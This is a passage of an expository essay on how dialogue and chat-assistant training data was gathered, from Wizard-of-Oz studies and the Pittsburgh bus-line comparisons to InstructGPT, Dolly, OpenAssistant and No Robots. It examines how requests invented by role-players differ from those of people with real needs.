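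They might also have lost some made-up answers. The instructions told wizards to invent answers to the tourists' questions if necessary, which kept the conversation going and did little harm in a study of how people use an interface. As SFT targets, though, those answers would teach a model to confidently make things up when it doesn't know the answer.

Button interfaces work better when the task is narrow. *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018) describes a project in which people gave a robot spoken or written navigation instructions and a wizard answered for it. The researchers began with ordinary Wizard-of-Oz conversations and later gave the wizard a graphical interface for composing replies. The interface made the conversations faster and still covered most of the replies the wizard needed. Data collected with it also improved the software's understanding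 of instructions.

*CRWIZ* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) used menus so that the wizard didn't need expertise. It was designed to collect conversations about an emergency on an offshore energy platform, where the assistant has to follow procedures that most people don't know. In an earlier laboratory study, the wizard was a researcher who had learned these procedures from manuals. CRWIZ instead gave the role to untrained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. It connected two workers at a time. One played the platform's operator and could type anything, while the other played Fred, the emergency assistant, and mostly chose from a menu.

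The list came from a finite-state machine, which is a map of the situations a conversation can be in and the moves that lead from each one to the next. When the alarm went off, Fred's worker saw a few suitable sentences and some buttons for controlling robots. If she sent a robot to inspect the right tower, it found the fire, the conversation entered a new state, and new options appeared. Some moves stayed locked until the operator gave permission. If she got stuck, she could ask for a hint, and CRWIZ would highlight an option based on what the laboratory wizard had usually done. She could also type her own message, but that did not change the conversation's state.

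The workers mostly chose Fred's messages from the menu, typing only 2.29 percent themselves, compared with 58 percent in Edinburgh. In CRWIZ, the options changed with the situation and typing did nothing to advance the game, whereas the Edinburgh wizards had the same 40 buttons throughout. Expertise does not seem to explain the difference, since the trained wizard in the laboratory typed 1.72 percent. The menu also made Fred believable as an AI, and one operator complained that "the AI in the game was not helpful at all".

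That operator had a point. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues kept 145 conversations after discarding those in which a worker was clearly not taking part. The pair resolved the emergency within the six minutes allowed in only 14 of them (9.66 percent), compared with 96 percent in the laboratory study. The robots in the online version moved at realistic, slower speeds, and the researchers had expected few pairs to finish in time, so the untrained wizards shouldn't be blamed for the whole difference.

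The workers' choices still mattered. Pairs were more likely to succeed when Fred took more actions (a correlation of 0.475) and when he more often asked the operator to confirm one, as in "Which robot do you want to send?" (0.421). A model could learn from these conversations when to ask and when to act, but very little about how to phrase a reply, because the designers had written almost all of Fred's sentences. It could learn nothing about a procedure they had left out of the map.

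### Helpers who can do too much

Facebook M was an assistant in Facebook's Messenger app that ran from 2015 to 2018, with human staff handling the requests its software could not. Its users had real needs. Someone who asked M to book a table for dinner intended to eat there. In this respect, M's requests were better than any a labeler could invent.

M's replies depended on what its staff could do. A member of staff could telephone the restaurant, agree on a time and write, "Your table is booked for eight." A program that cannot make the call can learn to write the same sentence, and will then confirm bookings that do not exist. The staff's abilities probably affected users' later requests too, because users who found that M could handle a complicated errand had reason to bring it another.

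A company that collects demonstrations has to choose how much freedom to give its labelers. If they can write whatever a helpful person would write, the company gets replies as good as the best Edinburgh directions, mixed with promises the model cannot keep and claims it cannot back up. If they must stay within what the model could say and do, someone has to decide what those limits are. Dahlbäck and colleagues were reluctant to do this in 1993 because they could not predict what language technology would be capable of.

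A working model removes some of the guesswork. Schlögl and colleagues describe a sequence, which Dow and others proposed earlier, in which the wizard first simulates a component, later approves the real component's output, and finally steps in only when it fails. The limits then come from the machine, as they would have with the Linköping parser, but they are only the machine's limits at that time. A labeler correcting a model without web access might replace an invented opening time with "I can't look that up." Her reply is accurate when she writes it but becomes wrong once the developers give the model a search tool.

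## Do people acting out a task behave like people with a real need?

Unlike the people who booked tables through Facebook M, a recruited participant in a Wizard-of-Oz study usually doesn't need what she asks for. She wants to finish the assigned task and collect her pay, and the basil labeler is in much the same position. Researchers have to compare both kinds of user on the same system to find out how much this changes what people say. Two teams have done so on a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh.

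### Riders and recruits

Let's Go was an automated service that answered the Pittsburgh transit authority's customer line in the evenings and overnight, when no staff were on duty. It asked callers where they were, where they were going and when they wanted to travel. It confirmed each answer and then looked up a bus.

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared public calls to this service with calls by recruited participants. The researchers wanted participants typical of such experiments, so they first surveyed 15 published ones. Most of the recruits in those experiments were students or colleagues, only one team had looked for likely users of its system, and all but one had assigned fixed tasks. Following the usual practice, Ai and colleagues recruited 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh, who called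 from a landline in a laboratory to find buses for three assigned trips. The instructions showed places on maps and times as pictures to avoid suggesting any wording. The researchers paid participants for their time, with no bonus for finding a bus.

This produced 102 usable calls, which Ai and colleagues compared with 200 calls from the public over four days. The recruited callers completed 80.7 percent of their calls and the public 67 percent. A call counted as complete if the service learned enough to search its database and told the caller the result, so a completed call could still have given a wrong answer. The recruited callers did better even though one of their three trips required changing buses, which the service could not handle.

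The recruited callers also used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster. Members of the public interrupted more, asked for help more and pressed the telephone's keys more. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruited callers were more patient and tried harder, while the public may have been calling from the street or worrying about missing a bus. At the start of calls, 20 percent of the public's utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2 percent in the laboratory. These differences affect design because callers who need help but interrupt won't hear the end of a long help message. A message that works in the laboratory may therefore be useless to the public.

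The service opened with "What can I do for you?" Most members of the public answered with a route number, while the recruited callers often started with a place. Many of the public already knew which bus they took and only wanted to know when it would come. The recruited callers asked about journeys because the researchers had told them to. A designer who had only the recruited callers' laboratory calls would have built a trip planner, although the public mostly needed a timetable.

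Recruited callers and callers with a real need supplied information (a place, a time) in about the same share of their turns, and the service's requests and confirmations also took up similar shares. Ai and colleagues conclude that the conversations had a similar structure, and that recruited callers may be good enough for building simulated users at that level of detail. This seems a little generous, since the recruited callers gave significantly more yes-or-no answers and made fewer utterances that the service could not classify. However, the counts come from the speech recognizer's output, so less noise on the line could explain part of this.

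### The system that did best in the test

Three years later, four teams competed to answer the same telephone line, one of them with the system already in use. Black, Burger and colleagues report a control test and a live test in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*. In the control test, speech researchers from the competing institutions got scenarios from a website and called every system twice. System 2 had connection problems and did not take part in the live test. In July and August 2010, the other three systems took turns answering calls from the public, two days at a time.

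| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls completed, control test | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Calls completed, live test | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Word error rate, control test | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, live test | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Average call, control test | 155 seconds | 96 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Average call, live test | 111 seconds | 80 seconds | 126 seconds |

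Here a call counts as complete only if a person checking the logs found the answer correct. The word error rate is the number of words the speech recognizer got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the caller said.

System 3 won the role-played control test by about 15 points but finished well behind System 4 with the public. Its completion rate fell by 24.8 points, nearly six times the standard error of the difference. The other two systems' rates fell by 4.6 and 2.7 points, with standard errors of about 5 points, so both falls could be chance. The role-played test was therefore roughly right about those two systems but greatly overestimated how well System 3 would do with the public.

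Black and colleagues sorted System 3's calls by outcome. Out of every 100 control calls, it gave a bus time in 84 and was right in about 75. It correctly told another 15 callers that it had no bus for them, and left one without an answer. Out of every 100 live calls, it gave a time in only 56, but was wrong in just three or four of these. It told 30 callers that it had no bus, wrongly in 18 cases, and left 14 without an answer. The times it gave the public were more reliable than the ones it gave the researchers, and in most of its failures with the public it either wrongly said it had no bus or gave no answer.

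The likely cause is speech recognition errors, since the system's word error rate rose by half. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which Black and colleagues think helped it recognize what the public said. The researchers who called in the control test may have depended less on such guidance because they had built similar systems themselves.

The tests differed in several ways besides whether the callers had a real need. The control callers were specialists from around the world, and most of them did not know Pittsburgh. They generally called from quieter places. Telephone faults may also have kept some live calls from reaching System 3. The scoring also affected the groups differently, because every call without an answer counted as a failure, even if the caller hung up because the bus had arrived, which could only happen to someone who was waiting for one.

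A developer choosing a system can ignore the reasons, because the control test would have misled her regardless. But the 24.8 points do not measure the effect of pretending to need a bus.

The setting alone can change role-played conversations a lot. *The Lab vs The Crowd* (Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie, 2020) compared two collections of the offshore emergency conversations for which CRWIZ was built. In the laboratory, participants spoke and a researcher played the assistant. Online, pairs of crowd workers typed to each other. The laboratory conversations were about twice as long (49 turns against 25), although the operators' messages were about the same length (4.4 words against 4.6). Models reached similar accuracy with less than half as many laboratory conversations as online ones. One online operator ordered a robot to put out the fire before any robot had inspected it, a shortcut the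 researchers never saw in the laboratory. Nobody in either collection had a real need, so these differences must come from the place, the medium or the person playing the assistant. Some of the gap between recruits and riders in Pittsburgh may also have nothing to do with need.

### Told what to want

De Vries and colleagues have no objection to a person playing the machine. Their own ideal procedure uses such a "wizard" to collect training data, and they do not count it as a fault if the user knows a person is responding. They do object that researchers too often recruit the wrong people as users or tell those users too much.

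De Vries and colleagues find five faults in existing datasets. In some, a program generated the users' sentences from templates or a grammar, which tends to produce sentences that are either very simple or unreadable. Others use an artificial task that nobody would want an assistant for, such as a game in which players identify an object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. Often the people who wrote the requests are not prospective users. For the Spider dataset, for example, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover certain kinds of database query, and some of their questions read like translations of a query into English. Scripts are also common, and they determine what the user asks for and suggest how to phrase it. Finally, some datasets use questions from people who wanted the answers, but include only one question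 per person. In an experiment that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36 percent of the questions people asked a database depended on what came before.

Their main example of scripting is MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 typed conversations in which a tourist in Cambridge asks a clerk about hotels, restaurants, trains and the like. The paper *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) explains that a program picked requirements, such as a price range, a part of town and a number of guests, at random from a list of everything the database covered. The program turned these into sentences and showed them a few at a time to a crowd worker playing the tourist, who read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Another worker, playing the clerk, entered the tourist's requirements into a form, searched the database and replied. Several workers could contribute to one conversation, and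 1,249 took part in all. According to *Where is the context?* (2020), those playing the tourist "were asked to want to achieve a certain goal".

The tourist in one of Budzianowski and colleagues' instruction sheets wants a four-star hotel in the center with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday. The tourist also wants a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area or, if there is none, a British one. The researchers sometimes made the first choice impossible on purpose, because real customers change their minds, but they also wrote the second choice on the sheet.

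De Vries and colleagues give examples of workers copying the wording of such sheets. One sheet said that the restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south", and the worker wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." A request for "a Chinese restaurant" would have been more natural. Another sheet contained the program's clumsy phrase "should be in the type of hotel", and the worker asked for a place that "should be in a type of hotel". The scripts also limit each search to two attempts and have the tourist finish one booking before starting the next, so nobody changes their dinner plans after seeing the train times.

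Budzianowski and colleagues claimed that their easy-to-follow goals led to more diverse and richer language. MultiWOZ contains 23,689 different words and symbols, about twice as many as the next-richest collection they list, but it is also much larger than the others and covers thousands of different errands. We also can't tell from the count whether the words came from the workers or from their sheets.

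Frommherz and Zarcone checked this and tried a remedy in *Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German* (2021). They collected 113 German conversations, called CROWDSS, by the same turn-by-turn method, but wrote the scenarios by hand and made them vague. In one scenario, the user came to love baguettes and cheese during several holidays in Brittany with his girlfriend. He wants to take her out tonight and bring Benno the dachshund, and the evening should be neither too expensive nor the cheapest possible. The worker has to work out that he needs a table for two at a French restaurant that allows dogs. They compared the results with 113 MultiWOZ conversations of similar length about restaurants.

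| | MultiWOZ sample | CROWDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Details in the user's messages that the scenario had specified | 95% | 75% |
| The scenario's content words that the user repeated | 51% | 15% |
| Details the user gave in exactly the scenario's wording | 85% | 15% |
| Conversations that followed the scenario's order | 46 of 113 | 5 of 113 |

The vaguer scenarios also let users make their own decisions. In the MultiWOZ sample, users changed a requirement 43 times, and every new choice was on the sheet. In CROWDSS they did so 31 times, and 27 of the new choices were their own. One user asked for a restaurant in the north of the town, although the scenario named no area. The user probably did this because the researchers had supplied a map with the user's car marked on it.

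The samples are small and in different languages, but German grammar can't explain a drop from 85 to 15 percent. Part of the drop was inevitable, because nobody would request a table by copying a sentence about holidays in Brittany. Frommherz and Zarcone show that role-players will use their own words if the instructions give them nothing convenient to copy, but not that the resulting requests resemble those of someone who is hungry. Their users weren't planning a real dinner either, and three quarters of the details they mentioned still came from the researchers.

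### Questions from people who can see the answer

Requests can be unrealistic even when workers have no script. *VQA* (2015), a dataset of over 760,000 questions about pictures, gave its crowd workers no requirements to copy. Its creators mentioned helping visually impaired people as a possible use, as De Vries and colleagues point out, but the workers could see. Each looked at a photograph and followed the instruction to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer from the picture. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that the researchers also tried asking for questions that would be difficult for a toddler or an alien, but chose the robot because it led to more varied and more difficult questions.

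Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built a dataset from questions blind people had asked. Since 2011, users of the VizWiz phone app had taken pictures, recorded spoken questions about them and received answers, often from crowd workers. The researchers removed anything that might identify someone and published about 31,000 of the questions with new answers. People wanted to know what kind of soup was in a can, when something expired or what temperature the oven was set to. The most common question was "What is this?" About a fifth required reading text.

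For 28.63 percent of the questions, at least half of the people answering judged that the picture did not make an answer possible. The picture might be blurred, show the wrong side of the package, or show mostly a finger, and the person who took it could not check. Workers on *VQA* had no occasion to ask such questions, because they were looking at the picture as they wrote and had instructions to write questions that could be answered from it.

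Gurari and colleagues then tested three models of the time. Trained on the second version of the *VQA* data, the models had an accuracy of about 0.14 on the blind users' questions. After further training on VizWiz, they reached about 0.47, while people reached 0.75. Most of this gain came from the unanswerable questions, which made up about a third of the total in the researchers' breakdown by answer type. One model's accuracy on these rose from 0.07 to 0.78, about three quarters of its overall improvement. So what it had mainly failed to learn from the sighted workers' questions was when to reply that the picture does not show the answer.

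Need was only one of the differences here as well. The VizWiz users were blind, spoke their questions and took their own photographs, while the *VQA* workers were sighted, typed and used pictures from an existing collection. To separate the effect of need from the other differences, a researcher would need questions that sighted people asked because they wanted to know the answers. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports finding no such dataset from a comparably natural setting. The models that Gurari and colleagues trained on VizWiz did poorly on the *VQA* questions (0.22 to 0.32), so training on real questions did not prepare them well for invented ones. Blind users' questions had a median length of five words, similar to what researchers had found in the artificial datasets.

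Two well-known collections of questions, SQuAD and Natural Questions, use only text, which avoids the complications of sight and speech. For SQuAD, hired workers read a Wikipedia passage and wrote questions whose answers appear in it word for word. The questions in Natural Questions come from Google's search logs, and people typed them because they wanted to know something.

*TyDi QA* (2020), which introduces a similar dataset in several languages, explains that when question writers have seen the answer, their questions tend to share many words with the text. Writers who don't know the answer tend to leave the question underspecified, as in "What is sugar made from?", which could be about plants or chemistry. Someone who had just read a paragraph about sugar beet would probably make clear which she meant.

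*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that, on average, 53 percent of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in its passage, compared with 46 percent for OneStopQA, a dataset whose questions require more inference. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any question about a passage will share its topic words and many of the short common ones. Shared pairs of neighboring words are better evidence that a question borrows its wording from the passage, and the overlap for pairs is 20 percent for SQuAD and 12 percent for OneStopQA. *Beat the AI* (2020) finds that a SQuAD question and its passage share a run of three words on average, and that questions with less overlap were harder for all three models it tested.

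When question writers borrow words from the answers, a system can do well on the test just by matching those words. *TyDi QA* cites a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that simple word-matching methods did well when the writers had seen the answers, but more powerful models had an advantage when they had not. By 2020, models had mostly solved SQuAD, whose question writers had seen the answers, but not Natural Questions, which uses real search queries.

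The people who wrote questions for *TyDi QA* were not searching for anything when the researchers recruited them. They wrote about topics that interested them but that they did not know well, without seeing the answers. So people without a real need may still avoid this fault if they don't know the answer. The basil labeler could have written about a plant she had never grown and left the reply to a colleague who had grown it.

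### What acting leaves intact

Dahlbäck and colleagues acknowledged the basic objection in 1993, which is that role-players' reasons for seeking information or ordering equipment are not really their own. But they thought that acting affects some parts of behavior much more than others. Researchers interested in users' goals and plans should treat role-players with caution, but role-players are more likely to give valid evidence about features of language that people do not consciously control. For example, a woman pretending to buy a holiday in Greece might explore the alternatives less thoroughly than a real customer because she wants to finish within the time available, but there is no obvious reason why pretending should change when she says "it" and when she repeats the name of the hotel.

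Their interviews offer some support for this. When asked which aspects of language would be hardest for a computer, participants most often named correcting spelling and knowing enough words. Nobody mentioned pronouns or links between messages. The transcripts fit these answers, since they contain few spelling mistakes but many messages that make sense only given earlier ones. The participants may have taken care over what they thought was difficult, and they evidently didn't notice that they were relying on context. De Vries and colleagues mention a similar finding from a simulated sales assistant in 1983, where people tended to write fragments even when told to make every message complete in itself.

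Later comparisons support the warning about goals. The recruited callers in Pittsburgh asked about different things from real riders, and the MultiWOZ tourists settled for whatever alternative was on their sheet. Dahlbäck and colleagues expected pretend customers to hurry, but the recruited callers in both Pittsburgh studies stayed on the line longer than the public. In both cases, the assigned task determines when the participant stops. She continues until she has completed it, even if a real rider would have given up sooner, and then stops, even if a real holidaymaker would have compared more islands.

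There is less evidence about the unconscious habits. None of these comparisons between real and pretend users counted pronouns, and Frommherz and Zarcone removed them before measuring which words people had copied. Speaking rate, which people rarely choose deliberately, did differ in Pittsburgh, though street noise could explain that. MultiWOZ also suggests that people pick up phrases from an instruction sheet without necessarily meaning to, so even a habit that does not depend on having a real need may change when people are given ready-made wording. For this reason, Dahlbäck and colleagues recommended open scenarios with more than one acceptable outcome and several ways of reaching it.

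On this evidence, role-players are a reliable guide to roughly how long questions are and how often callers supply a fact. They are probably also reliable for the use of pronouns and fragments, if they weren't given the sentences to use. They are a poor guide to what people ask about, how much they already know, whether their questions have answers, and when they give up.

That division was more reassuring in 1993 than it is for chat assistants. Programs then struggled with pronouns and fragments, so data on them was useful even from people pretending to plan holidays. Current language models handle both easily. A request for a demonstration now has to supply a situation worth practicing on, which depends mostly on the things role-players get wrong. A labeler pretending to own a dying basil plant will write "it" wherever a gardener would, but she is much less likely than a real owner to fail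 to mention watering, blame the wrong thing, or ask how to save a plant that is already dead.

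## Who wrote the demonstrations for chat assistants, and how real were the requests?

OpenAI's first instruction-following models learned mostly from requests invented for training. The company already offered GPT-3, a pretrained language model that continued whatever text a customer typed. Customers usually typed the beginning of what they wanted, such as a numbered list of baby names with the first two filled in, and seldom typed plain instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they therefore asked labelers to make up some instructions to train on.

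### How InstructGPT got its first requests

OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. To write and rate replies, it hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The test did not measure whether a candidate could invent a request that a customer might send.

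Nineteen of the labelers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers to write three kinds of request. For "plain" requests, labelers could choose any task, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" requests, they wrote an instruction with several solved examples. For "user-based" requests, they worked from the plans that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

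The user-based requests were the most likely to reflect real needs, but the labelers who wrote them learned of those needs secondhand, because another labeler had first rewritten the applications as vague, general tasks to keep them anonymous. A plan to write listings for used boats might have become "write product descriptions", and the labeler writing the request would have had to invent the product, the buyer and the seller's concerns.

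Few-shot requests look nothing like a question in a chat. If a labeler writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supplies five tweets with their answers, the researchers could turn these into five demonstrations, each with four solved tweets and the remaining one for the model to label. The target in each is a single word, such as "Positive", and one labeler's idea counts as five demonstrations in the size of the dataset.

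OpenAI trained a first model on this material and opened it to customers as a beta version in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues collected these prompts, removed near-duplicates, and kept at most about 200 from each customer. The three stages of InstructGPT's training ended up with very different mixtures of invented and real requests:

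| Training data | Requests labelers wrote | Requests customers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers made up 89 percent of the requests in the SFT data, which contained the replies that InstructGPT learned to copy. They made up only 20 percent of the requests in the reward model data, which contained judgments about which replies were better, and the rest were real. The 11,295 invented requests in the SFT data include many repeats of the same instruction because of the few-shot method, so labelers must have thought up considerably fewer tasks.

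Kelley had built the calendar program CAL in much the same order. In such a process, later users respond to a system that earlier users helped build. Ouyang and colleagues print made-up prompts that imitate those of real customers, and the prompts differ between the two models. One GPT-3 example is "The name of the next Star Wars movie is", which the model is meant to complete, while an InstructGPT example is the question "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" People adapted to the machine they were using, as Dahlbäck and colleagues would have predicted, so what labelers had imagined earlier partly shaped the real requests.

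Some of the requests probably did not express a real need either. People go to the Playground to see what a model can do, and someone who asks for a story about a bear at the beach may have no use for the story. The researchers left out the prompts that customers' finished products sent to the model, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

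### Guessing what a stranger wanted

For the 1,430 customer requests, labelers wrote replies to users they could not question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing how replies were rated, that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". A labeler could therefore misunderstand what a user meant. This does more direct damage when writing a reply than when rating one, because the written reply becomes the target.

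Two of the imitation prompts show how little a labeler might have to work with. One reads, in full, "start with where". Another repeats the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" four times. Labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9 percent of the test prompts, which came from customers. That figure leaves out any prompt a labeler confidently misread, because she would have marked it as clear.

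The labeler also couldn't see where the reply would appear. Someone who asks for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents may be about to publish it, or may be a programmer checking whether the model is good enough to build a product on. The advertiser wants something short and usable, while the programmer might prefer several versions. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73 percent of their rankings, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high, but labelers can agree and still misjudge what the customer wants.

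The researchers told labelers to do their best to infer the user's intention and to skip a request if the task was very unclear. They also told them to consider whether a reply was true and whether it could do harm. When these aims conflicted, labelers producing training data were to put helpfulness to the user first. The detailed instructions that Ouyang and colleagues print are for rating outputs in the final evaluation, not for writing demonstrations, and they put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks.

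Letting labelers skip unclear requests was sensible, since a guess would have made a poor target, but it also removed many of the cases in which the best reply is a question. Raters were instructed to favor a reply that asks for clarification when a request is too confusing. A model can learn to do this from demonstrations only if some of them contain clarifying questions, and labelers who skip confusing requests have fewer chances to write them.

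Ouyang and colleagues found a related gap in the finished model. When they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer included several theories, one of which was that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspect this happened because few prompts in the training data assumed something false. Invented requests would rarely do so, because a labeler making up a question generally knows enough not to build a mistake into it, whereas a person with a mistaken belief does so without noticing. But customers supplied most of the requests for the later stages of training, so invented requests can't be the whole explanation.

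### ChatGPT's trainers write both sides

For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI used the same methods as for InstructGPT but changed how it collected the data. Its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult model-written suggestions. An article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website reports that in the months before the release, OpenAI hired hundreds of people who used an early version of the chatbot, showed it how to respond to particular questions, rated its responses and corrected its mistakes.

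A trainer who writes both sides of a conversation cannot misread the user's intention, because it is her own. The model will still have to infer what users mean when it answers strangers. For example, a trainer might picture her basil on a dark windowsill, forget to mention the windowsill in the question, and then recommend more light. Her reply fits the situation she pictured, but someone who had only the question could not have known to write it.

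A trainer who writes both sides of a conversation can write the follow-up questions a chat assistant has to handle, such as "What about in winter?", after seeing the first reply, as a real user would. This is a clear advantage over InstructGPT's data, which included some chat but consisted mostly of requests for a single answer. However, the trainer is unlikely to write what a user sends when a reply has missed the point, since she wrote the reply herself and presumably thought it was good.

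A trainer who accepts a suggestion, or edits it lightly, acts less like Kelley's wizard and more like the wizards who approve the output of a working component. This helps keep the reply within what a model can do. But the suggestion also gives the trainer wording to copy, much as the MultiWOZ sheets did for people playing tourists, which makes it hard to tell how much of the target a person wrote.

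### Dolly: employees in a contest

ChatGPT's success made other organizations want data of this kind. Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, could not train on ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI's terms forbid using them to build a competing model. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company instead asked its 5,000 employees to write the examples, which could be questions with answers, summaries, pieces of creative writing or other material that a model might learn from.

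SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Databricks ran the project as a contest. The tasks included opinion questions, such as "Why do people like comedy movies?", summaries of Wikipedia passages, and love letters. The dataset, known as Dolly after the model Databricks trained on it, has 15,015 requests with replies. ThePrint reports that the employees worked in 40 countries and that the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, estimated the cost at millions of dollars. Even at $2 million, each request and reply would have cost more than $130.

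Databricks's description of the dataset lists eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper and one for anything else. Employees saw a short description of the task and some examples. They could not use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which was allowed for certain categories. Databricks kept the guidelines brief so that more people would finish the task, and warns users that this may have made the results less consistent.

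Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer questions that their colleagues had written, so people could ask questions without having an answer in mind. But the rules for answering undid some of this benefit. Employees had to rephrase the question first, which replaced the asker's wording with that of someone who knew the answer. They were also told to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, which kept out wrong answers but also excluded questions for which an honest reply would be "I don't know."

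### OpenAssistant: volunteers and a lottery

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public project with a much larger group of contributors, more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers. The project produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Of these, 8,576 were synthetic and people submitted the rest.

The project's website divided each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and others labeled the messages or ranked the replies. A volunteer could continue the conversation as the user without having written the first request. For example, she might read a stranger's question about a basil plant, along with a stranger's answer, and have to imagine the next question, which a real owner would base on what happened to the plant.

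Making up requests was so popular that the organizers introduced a lottery to decide which ones would get replies. In the published data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were a single request with no reply. Replying as the assistant took more effort, often including outside research, and earned more points on the project's leaderboards. The reply page had a progress bar to encourage longer messages, although the written guidelines asked for concise ones.

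The headline number of messages therefore makes the training data look larger than it is. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 complete conversation trees, which are branching conversations with all planned messages and checks finished. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) starts from the released training and validation files and keeps 22,079 English requests after removing duplicates and messages of unsuitable length.

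The volunteers were not typical of the people who now use chatbots. In a survey with 270 responses, 89.1 percent identified as male, and the median age was 26. More than half had already contributed to other community projects. The organizers recruited respondents through the chat service Discord, where the project's most active members gathered, so the survey may not describe occasional contributors well. But the active members matter most here, because a few of them wrote a large part of the dataset.

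Kilcher and colleagues suggest that assigning topics, for example from a random Wikipedia page, could reduce this bias. This would probably spread the topics more evenly, but it would also give the writer even less reason to want the answer, since a young man who chooses to ask about a programming problem may have had that problem.

By the spring of 2023, the organizers already had to check whether people playing the assistant were submitting ChatGPT's answers. They banned people who pasted them in and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but they acknowledge that some of ChatGPT's text probably remained.

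### No Robots: a copied mixture

Later in 2023, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released 10,000 demonstrations under the name No Robots. Lambert, whose textbook explains SFT, was one of its creators. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators", but the sections on who they were and how they worked are blank, so users of the dataset cannot judge how skewed the group of contributors was.

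The No Robots card gives the number of examples in each category, and the creators evidently took the proportions from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6 percent of customers' requests asked the model to generate text, and No Robots has 4,560 such requests. It also has 1,240 open questions, which were 12.4 percent of the InstructGPT requests, and 1,120 brainstorming requests, which were 11.2 percent. The only differences are ten extra chats and a coding category in place of "other".

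This is a sensible way to keep role-players from writing only what they find easy or amusing, but it sets only the proportions, not the requests themselves. In one example on the card, the assistant plays Bunny, a timid chatbot that stutters. The user asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down, who founded Coca-Cola, and when the musician Loyle Carner's first album came out. It is hard to imagine someone needing those three answers in that order, and the questions are there to give the assistant a chance to show the stutter.

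The proportions also came from OpenAI's early Playground customers, so a dataset can match them exactly and still poorly represent people who use a chatbot on their phones.

### Invented requests beside real ones

Researchers do not always distinguish real users' requests from requests written for a dataset. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists OpenAssistant and Dolly among datasets "based on real user conversations", and describes OpenAssistant as containing real-world conversations between humans and an AI assistant. But volunteers wrote nearly all of OpenAssistant's user and assistant messages, and Databricks employees wrote Dolly for a contest. A reader who relied on the survey's category would treat these requests as evidence of what users want.

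The best-known comparison of request topics is in the InstructGPT paper, where Ouyang and colleagues report that classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers used the models for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Public training sets such as FLAN and T0, which turn existing language-processing tasks into instructions, leaned toward classification and question answering. Their creators favored tasks that a program can score, and a program can check a tweet's label much more easily than it can judge the quality of a story. Ouyang and colleagues give this difference in tasks as one reason raters preferred InstructGPT to models trained on those sets.

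*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), led by a different Ouyang, later reported a similar result. It compared a large collection of users' queries to GPT models with the tasks in academic benchmarks. Users often wanted help with design and planning, which the benchmarks mostly neglected or treated differently.

Neither comparison shows that people playing users choose the wrong topics, because researchers assembled FLAN, T0 and the benchmarks from academic exercises, without anyone playing a user. The comparisons do show what happens when people choose a dataset's contents for convenience, and role-players can also choose what is convenient. Dolly's contestants, for instance, could summarize a Wikipedia passage without having to think of a problem.

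Researchers sort requests in different ways, so the percentages for each topic are hard to compare across collections. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with five chatbots, uses seven categories, including "practical guidance", "seeking information" and "self-expression". InstructGPT's categories mostly describe what the model has to do, such as rewrite or extract. The basil question would count as "open QA" in InstructGPT's scheme. In *ShareChat*'s, it would presumably count as practical guidance, along with requests classed as brainstorming in InstructGPT's.

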